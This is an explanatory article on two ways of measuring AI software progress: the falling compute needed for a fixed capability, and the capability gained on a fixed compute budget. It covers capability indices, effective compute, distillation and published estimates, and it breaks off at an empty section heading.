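# Two measures of AI software progress: the falling cost of a fixed capability and the capability gained on a fixed budget

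## What it means for AI software to improve

AI software progress is the improvement in artificial intelligence that comes from better algorithms, training data and training methods, rather than from more or faster chips. Researchers measure it by tracking either how much less computation developers need each year to reach a fixed level of ability, or how much more capable a model they can train each year with a fixed amount of computation.

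Estimates differ widely on how fast the computation needed for a fixed capability falls. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. It includes the caveat that this guess could change from one day to the next. Forecasters use such figures in models of how fast AI could advance once AI systems do AI research themselves. A forecast may need either the fall in computation or the rise in capability on a fixed budget, and the difference matters a good deal.

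### Compute and software

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it outputs. A large language model has billions of them. The model first learns to predict text, which is called pre-training. In post-training, the developer trains it further, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass some check.

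Running compute, also called inference compute, is the number of operations a trained model uses each time it performs a task. A developer uses training compute once per model but running compute for every answer. Running compute therefore determines how many copies of a model a given stock of chips can run at once. If each task takes half as many operations, the same chips can do twice as many tasks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, but this is an upper bound that assumes the agents run on cheap models.

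Software can reduce the compute needed to train a model or the compute needed to run it, and reducing one does not necessarily reduce the other. Reasoning models, for example, work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, and they reached scores that earlier models could not, partly by using more compute to answer each question.

AI software includes algorithms, data and training methods. Replacing the LSTM (an older type of neural network for text) with the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) changed the algorithm. Filtering web pages, finding a better mix of sources and generating synthetic text change the data. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers changes the training method. Many papers call all of this "algorithmic progress", which the Epoch AI essay considers a misnomer because data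 may account for most of the gain. The essay compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs do not look that different. Heavily processed and synthetic data could explain much of this gap, and developers do spend billions of dollars on data. The essay does not claim that this explanation is sufficient, because some studies that tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data still found very fast progress.

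### One graph, read two ways

A graph can show improvement in AI software, with capability on the vertical axis and the logarithm of training compute on the horizontal axis, so that each equal step to the right multiplies compute by ten. Models of increasing size trained with the same recipe, meaning a particular set of algorithms and data, have scores that fall roughly on a rising straight line. Models trained with an improved recipe fall on another line, above and to the left of the old one.

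The horizontal gap between the two lines shows how much less compute the new software needs to reach the same capability. If the old recipe needed 10^25 FLOP to reach a given height on the graph and the new recipe needs 10^24, the new software has an efficiency factor of 10. The fixed-capability measure is this factor per year. For training compute, it is often called catch-up progress, because it describes how quickly a developer with a smaller budget can match what the leaders did earlier.

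The vertical reading holds the compute budget fixed. At a given point on the compute axis, say 10^25 FLOP, the vertical distance from the old line to the new one is the extra capability that the same compute now produces. The fixed-budget measure is this gain per year. It is expressed in whatever units capability is measured in, so comparing it with a factor such as "10× a year" requires some conversion.

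Effective compute connects the two readings. It is physical training compute multiplied by the software's efficiency relative to that of a reference year. A model trained on 10^25 FLOP with software ten times as efficient as that of 2023 has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP in 2023 terms, because a developer using the 2023 recipe would have needed that much to get the same result. The measure is useful because it puts hardware and software growth on the same scale. If a company triples its physical compute in a year in which software becomes four times as efficient, its effective compute rises twelvefold.

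This accounting assumes that the old and new lines are parallel. If better software also makes the line steeper, the efficiency factor depends on where along the line one measures it.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a different problem. DistilBERT, an early example that the Epoch AI essay cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of BERT's training compute. On the graph, that is a shift to the left by a factor of about thirty. But part of the saving appears only because the count for the small model leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. The shift also does not extend to higher capabilities. If the largest model anyone has trained used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can produce a copy of it with less compute, but it gives no way to turn another 10^25 FLOP into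 a better model. Measured in effective compute, the developer would have a budget thirty times larger, but could not use it to surpass the best existing model.

### Putting capability on a scale

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, can supply numbers for the vertical axis, but a single benchmark covers a narrow band of difficulty. Weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%, and scores on a popular benchmark often rise from one extreme to the other within a year or two.

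Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by stitching many benchmarks into one capability index. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and suppose that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which describes the public version of the index, compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. As a model gains ten points on the public scale, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on the benchmark with the shallow slope and from 25% to 72% on the one with the steep slope.

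The 2025 paper fitted these quantities to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models need not be tested on the same benchmark, as long as a chain of shared benchmarks connects them. The fit does not use release dates or training compute. Leaving out compute matters for the graph, because an index that already included it would be of little use for studying how capability depends on compute.

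The zero point and unit size of a capability scale are arbitrary, as with temperature scales. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy benchmark of everyday reasoning. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The frontier, meaning the most capable models at each date, rises by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), so the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 equals roughly two years of average progress.

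The public Epoch Capabilities Index uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale, so one unit equals about 24 points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. The conversion is approximate because the public index has since added new data and changed its fitting method. According to Epoch AI's trend data, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

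Developers at the frontier have been raising their training budgets as well as improving their software, so these slopes reflect both, and none of them is a rate of software progress alone. As long as budgets keep growing, capability at a fixed budget must rise more slowly than capability at the frontier.

The other common scale is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with 50% probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals to do most of the tasks (mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity) and times them. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve to its success rate as tasks get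 longer and finds where the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's time horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes.

The time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model takes. A model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. Near the horizon, its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals were also unfamiliar with the projects, so "two hours" means two hours for a new hire or contractor.

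The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that the index tracks the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. In their fitted formula, each additional unit of the index corresponds to a horizon about 40 times longer. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows about 7.6-fold annually, doubling roughly every four months. The formula gives only a rough estimate for any single model, and its horizon for GPT-5 is about three hours, a third more than METR measured.

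Epoch AI's guide to the index describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure justifies such a claim. In Lewis's view, to say whether AI made a big leap or a small one, we would need a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of "better", as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of "hotter", whereas benchmark scores and related measures may exaggerate some improvements and understate others.

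The objection applies much more strongly to the vertical reading (capability gained at fixed compute) than to the horizontal one (compute saved at fixed capability). Measuring a compute saving only requires judging that an old model and a new one are equally capable. The saving is then measured in FLOP, so a tenfold reduction has a fixed meaning. Capability has no such fixed unit, so stretching the top of its scale makes the same improvement look larger.

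Both readings are less reliable if the benchmarks test the wrong things. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that the index, the logarithm of the time horizon and a mathematics index all rose two to three times faster for reasoning models than for earlier ones. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. A fourth measure, from a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard the organisation sets for its employees.

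METR has also been running out of tasks for measuring the time horizon. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it was using in May 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on checkable work remained exponential. The models did worse on work that calls for judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

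### Converting between rates

Papers on software progress report the fall in required compute in several forms. If the requirement falls by a factor of F each year, it falls by log₁₀ F orders of magnitude a year, its natural-log rate of decline is ln F a year, and it halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln F months.

| Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude a year | Natural-log rate a year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
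| 3× | 0.48 | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
| 10× | 1.00 | 2.30 | 3.6 months |
| 16× | 1.20 | 2.77 | 3.0 months |
| 60× | 1.78 | 4.09 | 2.0 months |

The choice of form changes how far apart two estimates look. A yearly factor of 60× is twenty times a factor of 3×, but as a rate it is 3.7 times as fast. The rate is the better guide to how the estimates compare because factors compound. Software that improves 3× a year needs a little under four years to improve 60×. The table applies only to falls in compute or cost. A time horizon that doubles every four months and a compute requirement that halves every four months are different quantities, and converting one to the other requires the slope of the line on the graph.

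A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI progress could accelerate once AI does AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes the loop that drives this acceleration, in which more capable AI adds research labour, which raises total research effort, which in turn makes AI more capable. Modellers need a rate of software progress because software can keep improving inside this loop when the supply of chips stays fixed. They also need it to compare past software progress with past research effort and so estimate how much progress more effort will bring.

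## When the two measures agree and when they separate

If each recipe's line on the graph is exactly straight, a single equation describes it. Ho and colleagues write it as

C = k ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k is the capability gained each time compute grows by a factor of about 2.7, which adds one to ln F. The height b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data, so a better recipe has a larger b.

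### Parallel lines

Suppose a year of software progress raises b by Δb and leaves k unchanged. A developer who trains with the same compute as last year then gets a model whose capability is Δb higher. This fixed-budget gain is the same for every budget.

To find the compute saving, hold capability constant. If the old recipe reaches C with compute F₀ and the new recipe reaches it with F₁, then

k ln F₀ + b = k ln F₁ + b + Δb

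so ln(F₀/F₁) = Δb/k, and the efficiency factor is

F₀/F₁ = exp(Δb/k).

Neither C nor F appears on the right-hand side, so the efficiency factor is the same at every level of capability. The fixed-budget gain equals k times the natural logarithm of this factor, so when the lines are parallel, anyone who knows k can convert either measure into the other.

Small errors in k can change the efficiency factor a lot, because k is in the exponent. With a fixed-budget gain of 0.30 units a year, the factor is exp(0.30/0.20), or 4.5× a year, if k is 0.20, and exp(0.30/0.12), or 12× a year, if k is 0.12. Both slopes are realistic, since Ho and colleagues found values from 0.12 to 0.20 in three families of Meta's Llama models. When k is low, extra compute adds little capability, so the old software would need much more compute to match the improvement.

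In practice the error is larger, because researchers usually estimate Δb by subtracting the gain due to extra compute from the total rise in capability and attributing the rest to software. Suppose the frontier rises by 0.55 units in a year in which training compute grows fourfold. If k is 0.20, compute accounts for 0.28 of the rise and software for 0.27, which implies an efficiency factor of about 4. If k is 0.12, compute accounts for only 0.17 and software for 0.38, which implies a factor of about 24. Lowering k from 0.20 to 0.12 therefore raises the estimated fixed-budget gain by about 40% and the efficiency factor about sixfold.

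### A steeper line

Better software may also change the slope. Suppose the slope k rises from 0.15 to 0.18, and the old and new lines meet at some small amount of compute, where capability is zero. A developer has a million times that much compute. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.82, so the old software gives a capability of 0.15 × 13.82 = 2.07 and the new software gives 0.18 × 13.82 = 2.49.

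The compute saving now depends on the capability level at which it is measured. The new software reaches the old level, 2.07, with 100,000 times the compute at the meeting point. That is a tenth of the developer's budget, so the backward-looking factor is 10. The old software would need about 16 million times the compute at the meeting point to reach the new level, 2.49. That is about 16 times the budget, so the forward-looking factor is about 16. Both factors come from the same capability gap between the old and new levels. Dividing the gap by the new slope gives the logarithm of 10, and dividing it by the old slope gives the logarithm of 16, so the factors are equal when the slopes are equal.

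| Budget (multiple of the compute where the lines meet) | Capability, old software | Capability, new software | Backward-looking factor | Forward-looking factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 1.04 | 1.24 | 3.2× | 4.0× |
| One million | 2.07 | 2.49 | 10× | 16× |
| One billion | 3.11 | 3.73 | 32× | 63× |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the efficiency factor as a function of compute, f(C). The new algorithm needs C/f(C) compute to match what the old one achieves with C. In the example, f(C) is 10 when C is one million and 16 when C is 16 million. Below the level of compute at which the two algorithms perform equally, f(C) is less than one and the new algorithm does worse. A method that later proves valuable can therefore look like a failure in a small experiment.

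The new software is the same in every row of the table. If a developer adopts it and then raises the budget from a million to a billion, the backward-looking factor grows from 10 to 32 with no new invention. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a historical version of this example. If Transformers beat LSTMs by some factor at the scale of 2018 and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025, a developer who switched in 2018 and afterwards only bought more chips would appear to have made a further tenfold gain in algorithms.

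The choice of old software matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The efficiency factor of these models grows by about 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs, but stays at 2× when they are compared with ordinary Transformers. A yearly rate of software progress is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the reference software and the scale of compute.

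*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an extreme case to show what could happen if training compute stopped growing. In it, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. (Capability is measured on a scale proportional to effective compute, not to its logarithm.) With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A again to 20 adds nothing. With T at 20, raising A from 10 to 20 would double capability from 200 to 400. In this case, software seems to improve steadily while budgets grow, but better algorithms stop adding capability soon after budgets level off.

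Cunningham and colleagues also offer the reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large budgets because growing budgets gave them a reason to look for such algorithms and the means to test them. Under a lasting limit on compute, researchers might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This is hard to settle from the historical record, because frontier budgets were growing throughout.

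### Looking back and looking forward

The backward-looking factor suits questions about catching up. To predict when a smaller developer could reproduce a dangerous capability, a government needs to know how fast the compute required for that capability is falling. The evidence is also relatively easy to obtain because it comes from two existing models, the one that first reached the capability and a newer one that matches it with less compute.

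Effective compute at the frontier should be calculated with the forward-looking factor. The developer in the example has a model as good as the old software would have produced with 16 million units of compute, so its effective compute is 16 million. The backward-looking factor would give 10 million, which on the old line corresponds to a capability of 2.42, below the 2.49 the developer actually gets. The opposite mistake is to use the forward-looking factor to estimate how much less compute a rival needs to match an existing capability. With 16 times less compute than the original budget, a rival using the new software would reach 1.99, short of the 2.07 it was trying to match.

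Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, define effective compute in the forward-looking way, as the compute it would have taken to "scale up" 2012 models until they reached 2018 capabilities, allowing for more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Nobody ran that training. It would have been enormously expensive, and a developer with that much money would have used better methods.

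Hernandez and Brown could measure only a backward-looking factor. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. To estimate effective compute up to 2018, they multiplied the figure for that year, 25×, by the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs, which gave 7.5 million. By their own definition this mixes the two factors, and they argue that 25× is probably too low for the purpose because it leaves out the progress that made new capabilities possible. They suggest, for instance, that an early game-playing network called DQN might have needed at least a thousand times more compute to play Go as well as AlphaGo, the first system to reach that level.

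Researchers usually estimate the missing run by training a series of small models with the old recipe, fitting a line to the results and extending it to the new level. The estimate depends on the line staying straight well beyond the data. If the line flattens out below the new level, no amount of compute would be enough and the forward-looking factor is infinite. Hernandez and Brown note that comparisons with very old methods, such as brute-force search, give enormous factors that may not mean much, and they recommend looking at the whole curve in those cases.

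### Who gains from better software

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the leftward shift on the graph the access effect, because it lets more developers afford a given level of performance, and the upward shift the performance effect. The paper's horizontal axis is money, so cheaper chips count as well as better software. Performance is f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h converts an investment i into compute and f_a converts compute into performance, and both functions improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

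They imagine three developers with fixed budgets: a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with capability X. After one round of improvements the large investor can, after another the company can, and eventually the individual can too. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities the others lack. Someone who tracked only the falling cost of X would see the others catching up and could miss that the large investor still had an advantage.

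The two measures can separate when performance nears a ceiling. The compute needed for a fixed capability can keep falling quickly while the gain on a large fixed budget is close to zero. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a leader has almost no accuracy left to gain from better software. But the access effect continues, and smaller developers close the gap.

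The simple model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same improvements and that developers can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption. Leaders have raised their spending faster than others, which widens the gap. They have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. But when a company releases a model's parameters, others get its capabilities without training anything. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) similarly argues that if leaders keep their innovations to themselves, software progress could slow substantially for developers with small budgets, though those developers would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress remained shared.

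Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, show how widely estimates of software progress can differ within a single dataset. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15%, corrected for guessing, fell 50-fold. With smaller developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. But when they fitted parallel lines to all the models and allowed for differences between companies, they estimated that the software progress shared across the field was only 7.5-fold over the period.

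The fit by Mertens and colleagues can also be used to estimate the capability gained on a fixed budget. Ten times more compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, so a 7.5× improvement in software raises them by about 0.69. On the same budget, a model that would have scored 50% would score about 67%. The training compute of the best-scoring models grew nearly 5,000-fold, which raises the log-odds by about 2.9. This is why they attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

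The 50-fold and 7.5-fold figures are consistent. The larger one compares the first model to pass a low bar with the smallest model that later passed it, so it reflects the most efficient developer and the most successful training run. Even after accounting for company and release date, a model at the 90th percentile uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. The top-scoring model may not be one of the efficient ones. GPT-4.5, the top scorer at the end of the period, was less efficient relative to other OpenAI models than Llama 2 70B, the top scorer at the start, was relative to other Meta models.

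### Distillation and known targets

Distillation also makes the two measures diverge, because it lowers the cost of existing capabilities but does not by itself make higher ones reachable. This reduction can recur, since each better frontier model can serve as a teacher for better small models, which then pass levels that used to require a larger model. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes this as the main reason the compute needed to run a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. If that is right, part of the fall depends on developers continuing to train larger and better models. If frontier models stopped improving, the small models would approach their teachers' capabilities and the reductions from distillation would shrink.

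Whether distillation saves compute depends on whether the developer has access to an existing teacher model. If a student model takes 3% of its teacher's training compute, a follower who can obtain the teacher's outputs saves 97%, while a developer who must train the teacher first uses 103% of that compute in total. Ho and colleagues leave distilled models out of their main estimate because they want to relate capability to the compute of the final training run. Leaving them out makes less sense when forecasting how quickly capabilities will spread, because followers will distil whenever they have access to a better model.

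Distillation can still help the frontier indirectly. Small distilled models take less compute to run, which frees up chips for research. Developers can also train a model on answers that it or another model reached through long reasoning, so that it can reach them with less. The Epoch AI essay on software progress says there is some chance that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5. If so, o3 ended up well above GPT-4.5, at 2.51 against 2.09 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, presumably because it was also trained with reinforcement learning.

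Followers also have the advantage of knowing that their target is attainable. The first developer to reach it has to risk a large training run on methods that may fail, and pays for failed experiments along the way. Once the result is public, rivals can concentrate on the approach that worked. They may also learn details from publications, leaks or new employees. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to matching it within months and with less training compute. The Epoch AI essay attributes this to fast software progress, possibly with a good deal of distillation. Knowing that long reasoning worked probably helped DeepSeek too.

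The fixed-capability measure rises when followers match a leading model sooner, even if they save no more compute. If a follower matches the model with a tenth of the compute after one year, the measure is 10× a year. If the same saving takes six months, it is 100× a year. A leader trying to reach the next level of capability has no earlier model to follow.

### Gains that do not multiply

A rate of 10× a year compounds to 1,000× over three years only if each year's gain applies to the same capability. Suppose a model needs equal amounts of compute to learn to answer factual questions, do mathematics and write code. In the first year, better data cuts the compute for factual questions tenfold. In the second year, a new method does the same for mathematics, and in the third year, another does it for coding. Each year someone can truthfully report a tenfold gain. But after three years, a model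 with all three skills still needs a tenth of the original compute, so the total gain is only 10×.

Some gains are also temporary. A strict filter on web text may help a small model but be useless to a larger one that needs more text than the filter lets through. Engineering work on a particular set of chips can only achieve so much, because chips cannot be busy more than 100% of the time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, and problems with connecting them reduce this to 40% until its engineers bring it back to 60%. Counting their work as a 1.5× software gain and multiplying it by the growth in chips would count the same improvement twice.

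Even improvements to a single task can overlap. Gundlach and colleagues tested several changes to a small language model one at a time, and the separate efficiency gains multiplied to 21.7×. Making all the changes together made the model only 7.9× as efficient. Hernandez and Brown leave open how gains compound over long periods as the field moves from one benchmark to the next.

However, developers keep many old innovations. Current language models still use the Transformer, and many use mixture-of-experts designs. Hernandez and Brown credit most of the progress on image classification to techniques that were not specific to the task, such as normalisation (keeping the numbers inside a network within a steady range) and residual connections (shortcuts that carry information past some of its layers). They also found that efficiency doubled every 16 months at a lower level of accuracy and every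 17 months at a higher one. If the gains had been specific to one level, the two rates would probably have differed more. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the smaller changes they tested save the same proportion of compute at every scale. When an improvement does this, a saving measured on an old capability applies equally to a new one.

The reply covers only innovations that still work at larger scale, though. The Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that lots of innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Such an innovation does save compute at an old level of capability, but that saving is weak evidence of how much it would add to the next frontier model.

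## Direct comparisons of released models

The simplest way to measure software progress is to compare released models. This requires each model's release date, capability and training compute. Training compute is the hardest to get. Outsiders can only guess at it for many closed models, but they can estimate it if the developer publishes the model's size and the amount of text it learned from. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word).

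### Less compute for the same score

To measure the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, a researcher picks a level, such as a score of 30 on some index. The first model to reach 30 gives the first point on a graph of training compute against release date. Each later model adds a point only if it scores at least 30 with less compute than every earlier model that did so. With compute on a logarithmic axis, the slope of a straight line through the points gives the yearly rate of decline.

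Scher did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours international limits on AI development. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI's database, keeping only those rated "confident" or "likely". The capability scores came from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index then averaged ten benchmarks. Scher looked at every fifth point from 5 to 65. Eighty models had scored at least 5, but the line for each score passes through only two to eight of them.

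| Minimum score | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26× |
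| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 6× |

The median is 16× a year. Scher also took a weighted average of the slopes, using weights based on judgement, which gives 57× a year. Levels of 50 and above get no weight because their lines cover only a few weeks, and the lowest levels get a little less than the middle ones because the data on early, weak models are poor. The line at 45 is far steeper than its neighbours but gets about the same weight. Without it, the weighted average would be about 25×.

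The choice of data affects the median more than the weighted average. When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, the weighted average was 55× and the median 70×. With only the confident estimates, the weighted average was 47× and the median 13×. Drawing also on earlier research, Scher estimates overall that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Before the analysis, Scher had believed the figure was about 3×.

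As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP and beat the older model when it reasoned before answering. This elevenfold reduction in training compute should take about seven months at a rate of 57× a year, and more than ten months at 16× a year. The pair fits the higher rate, but it is not a random test, because Scher picked it partly expecting the newer model to be especially efficient.

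The newer model also wrote about seven times as much text to complete the index, and Scher estimated that running it cost $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model. Some of the saving in training compute therefore depended on using more compute to run the model. But reasoning cannot explain the whole saving, because the two models were already close in capability before post-training.

Because so few models determine each line, Scher tested how much the result depends on any one of them. The test removes one model from the line, lets any other model that now qualifies take its place, and fits the line again. At level 30, the result stayed between 14× and 26× a year. At level 10, which has only three models, it ranged from almost no decline to a ten-millionfold decline. At the other eight levels with any weight, no single removal brought the rate below about 8× a year. This is decent evidence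 that the true rate of decline in these data is well above 3×, but it does not rule out errors that affect many models in the same direction.

Ho and colleagues checked their main statistical estimate in an appendix, using nearly the same design. They grouped models into bands of capability 0.3 units wide on their own scale, such as 0.8 to 1.1. Within each band, they kept the first model and each later one that used less compute than all before it. They fitted a line wherever they had at least three models. In ten overlapping bands, the required compute fell by between 2× and 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The two steepest declines were in neighbouring bands that share most of their range, so they may well come from the same few models. In the two highest bands, which contain the most recent models, the required compute fell by only 2× a year.

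Both designs treat models of somewhat different capability as equals. Ho and colleagues group models into bands, and a model at the top of a band is 0.3 units better than one at the bottom. Based on the slopes they found for Meta's Llama families, making up that difference with the same recipe would take between 4 and 12 times as much compute. A later, weaker model in the same band can therefore seem to save a lot of compute even if its software is no better. Scher's minimum scores prevent this error, but the first model to reach a minimum can score well above it. GPT-4, for example, scored 21.5 and is the starting point for levels 5, 10, 15 and 20, although a model that scored 5 would have needed far less compute.

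### More capability from the same compute

In the same appendix, Ho and colleagues also measured progress at a fixed compute budget. They chose a budget and gathered all the models whose training compute was within a factor of √2 (about 1.4) of it. From these they kept each model that was more capable than all earlier ones in the group, and fitted a line to capability over time. The slope of that line is the fixed-budget measure, and calculating it requires no assumption about how much capability extra compute would have added.

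There was enough data for 19 budgets between about 10^23 and 10^26.7 FLOP. At these budgets, capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. For comparison, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 0.37 units above the original GPT-4.

This median agrees well with the 10× a year from the other design. If the lines are parallel, the two figures imply a slope k of 0.4 / ln 10, or about 0.17, which is within the range for the Llama families. The agreement is weak evidence, though, because both medians come from the same collection of models and the individual results behind them vary widely.

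Comparing a single pair of models trained with about the same amount of compute gives a lower rate. The Epoch AI essay on software progress compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The essay converts this gain into a compute saving using the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's models without reasoning. The result is a saving of 2× to 5× a year, or about 30× to 3,000× over five years.

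That figure is probably too low. The later models in the comparison, such as GPT-4, had both better software and more compute than GPT-3, so some of the improvement attributed to compute in this relationship came from software. On the other hand, gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, so it takes more compute to run, and OpenAI may have distilled it from a larger model.

More recent evidence suggests that the gain at a fixed budget depends heavily on the skill. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected the scores of several thousand models on six benchmarks. At each level of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They fitted this curve to open models from one period and counted how many models from the next period scored above it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share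 above the curve stayed within two percentage points of what they expected, so newer models did not do noticeably better with the same compute. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the curve.

The test could miss slow progress because most of the periods were only three months long, and at 0.4 units a year, capability rises by 0.1 units in that time. The last period ended in March 2025. Many of the models were also versions of the same few base models with different post-training, so a better base model would at first have had a limited effect on the sample. Still, the contrast with mathematics suggests that much of the recent gain at fixed pre-training compute comes from post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that before post-training, models were close to the best attainable scores on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro but far below them in mathematics. An index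 with a lot of mathematics will therefore show a larger gain than one without.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

If better software helps large training runs more than small ones, the yearly gain at a fixed budget should be larger for larger budgets. Ho and colleagues found a yearly gain of 1.6 units for the smallest budget, between 0.1 and 0.9 for the next sixteen, and 1.2 for the two largest. The gains for the two largest budgets are only weak evidence of scale dependence, because each comes from a line fitted to just three models, and the two groups of models overlap.

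Developers have used more than 10^26 FLOP only recently, so the lines for the largest budgets cover the period in which reasoning models spread. A steep line there could be due to the scale of the models or to the date, and more precise data of the same kind would not show which. To tell these apart, a researcher would need strong models trained with very different budgets over the same years, and Ho and colleagues write that they do not have enough of them. Distilled models add to the problem because they speed up measured progress mainly at low budgets.

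Comparisons at a fixed capability have the same problem. Developers reached low scores early with relatively little compute, and needed more compute for the high scores they reached later. In Scher's data, the lines for the four lowest levels begin with GPT-4 in March 2023, while the lines for levels above 45 begin in August 2025. A difference between low and high levels could reflect compute, the date or the kind of skill the index tests at each level.

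### What can distort the slope

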